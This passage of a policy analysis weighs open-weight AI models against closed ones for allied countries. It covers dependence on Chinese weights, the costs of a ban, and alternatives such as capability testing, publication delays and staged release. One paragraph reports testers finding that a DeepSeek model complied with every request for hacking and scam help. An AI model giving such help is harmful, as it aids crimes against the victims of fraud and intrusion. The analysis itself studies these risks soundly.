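Old weights are cheap and easy to keep, but somebody has to run them. Industry analysts at theCUBE Research give open weights eight out of ten both for control over where data goes and for control over operations. They warn that an organisation without the staff to maintain a model will hire a managed service and lose some of that control. The problem gets worse as a model ages, because hosts drop old models when few customers want them, and the remaining users have to run the software themselves.

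### Whether the extra dependence matters

Some analysts doubt that open weights make allies independent. A February 2026 Brookings report finds choke points at every level of AI, from minerals and energy to chips, networks and skilled staff. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries list what they depend on, spread purchases among suppliers and insist on being able to switch. A Lawfare essay on AI sovereignty notes that many countries have already accepted only partial control by relying on Nvidia's chips or Chinese open models.

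A Danish hospital with its own copy of Qwen still needs American chips. But a halt to chip sales would hurt the hospital only when its server wore out, perhaps five years later, while it could lose access to a closed model overnight. Open weights therefore protect allies well against a hasty order like the one in June, but poorly against an American government determined to put pressure on them for years.

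Allies may also be better off not depending on Chinese weights. Sharma and the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* both argue along these lines. The security case is that American government testers have found serious weaknesses in Chinese open-weight models, in five reports published since January 2025, according to a Just Security (2026) article from CNAS. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Help with scams harms the victims, but it poses little danger to a hospital that uses the model to draft letters.

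The concern about future versions is more serious. An ally that builds half its public services on Qwen would be in trouble if Beijing stopped releases in 2030. If Beijing is going to stop eventually, an earlier stop would be better for allies because they would have fewer workloads to move. They could prepare now by keeping their own training data and testing each workload on two unrelated models, as the Bulgarian developers effectively did when they moved from Mistral to Gemma.

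A ban might still be worth the loss if it prevented enough attacks. Allies would benefit too, since the best-documented recent attacks with a Chinese open-weight model hit South Korean banks. Suppose a joint ban saved a country €100 million a year in damage from hacking, but the additional dependence made a month-long cut-off €500 million more expensive. The country would benefit overall if the chance of such a cut-off was below 20% a year. Nobody has a reliable figure for either the savings or the chance of a cut-off.

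How a ban would affect allies depends heavily on who imposes it. An American ban alone would give them almost no extra security, so even a small loss of choice would outweigh it. A Chinese ban would bring a larger but temporary benefit. A joint ban would make allies most secure but also most dependent.

In return, allies could ask Washington to promise their security agencies early access to the best closed models, and 90 days' notice before suspending anyone's service. The notice period would bind a future president only if Congress wrote it into law. The law would probably include an exception for emergencies, and the officials who acted against Fable 5 believed they faced an emergency.

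### Testing and delay instead of a ban

A conditional rule could reduce misuse with much less harm to allies. In the example of the 100 workloads, a compulsory wait before publication would add to the 4.4 months by which open-weight models already trail closed ones. A six-month wait would raise closed models' advantage from 1.74 times to 3.7 times, which is still too small for the agency to move any workloads. The agency would move the first ten to closed services only if the wait exceeded about eight months, when the advantage would pass five times. Even with a year's wait, the share of workloads on closed services would stop at 70%, because new open-weight models would keep arriving.

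Anthropic's call for safety tests fits this approach. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, according to the blog post *Responsibility follows control*. Most allied users would not notice a test required only for the most capable models, since small models are enough for much of their work.

If a model failed the test, its developer could keep it closed, and an allied hospital would face the same choice as after a ban, but only for that model. Much would depend on how good the test is. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgments may be wrong, and that a model that passes a badly designed test spreads worldwide. The harm from an overly strict test is harder to measure, because nobody can count the hospitals that would have used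 a model if its developer had published it.

Allies would also care who runs the tests. If Mistral needed an American agency's approval before it could publish a model, France would become dependent on Washington in a new way. Britain and Japan already have institutes that test models' hacking ability, and governments could agree to accept each other's results. Smaller developers would need free or subsidised tests, since a fee that Alibaba could easily afford could be a burden for a university in Zurich.

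Officials have also considered regulating the licence attached to a model. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* describes a system in which an agency would approve licences before a developer released weights. The developer might release them in stages to a widening group of users. Staged release could help, because the first users can find problems while few people have the files. Stricter licence terms would mostly burden law-abiding users, such as allied hospitals.

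A waiting period could benefit allies if their defenders got the model first. Zhipu's partners had two weeks of early access to GLM-5.3. If a rule extended that to two months and included agencies such as ENISA, defenders could search European banks' software for flaws before criminals had the model. But Beijing would have to let a Chinese company send its best model to foreign security agencies, and would surely want its own agencies to have it at least as early.
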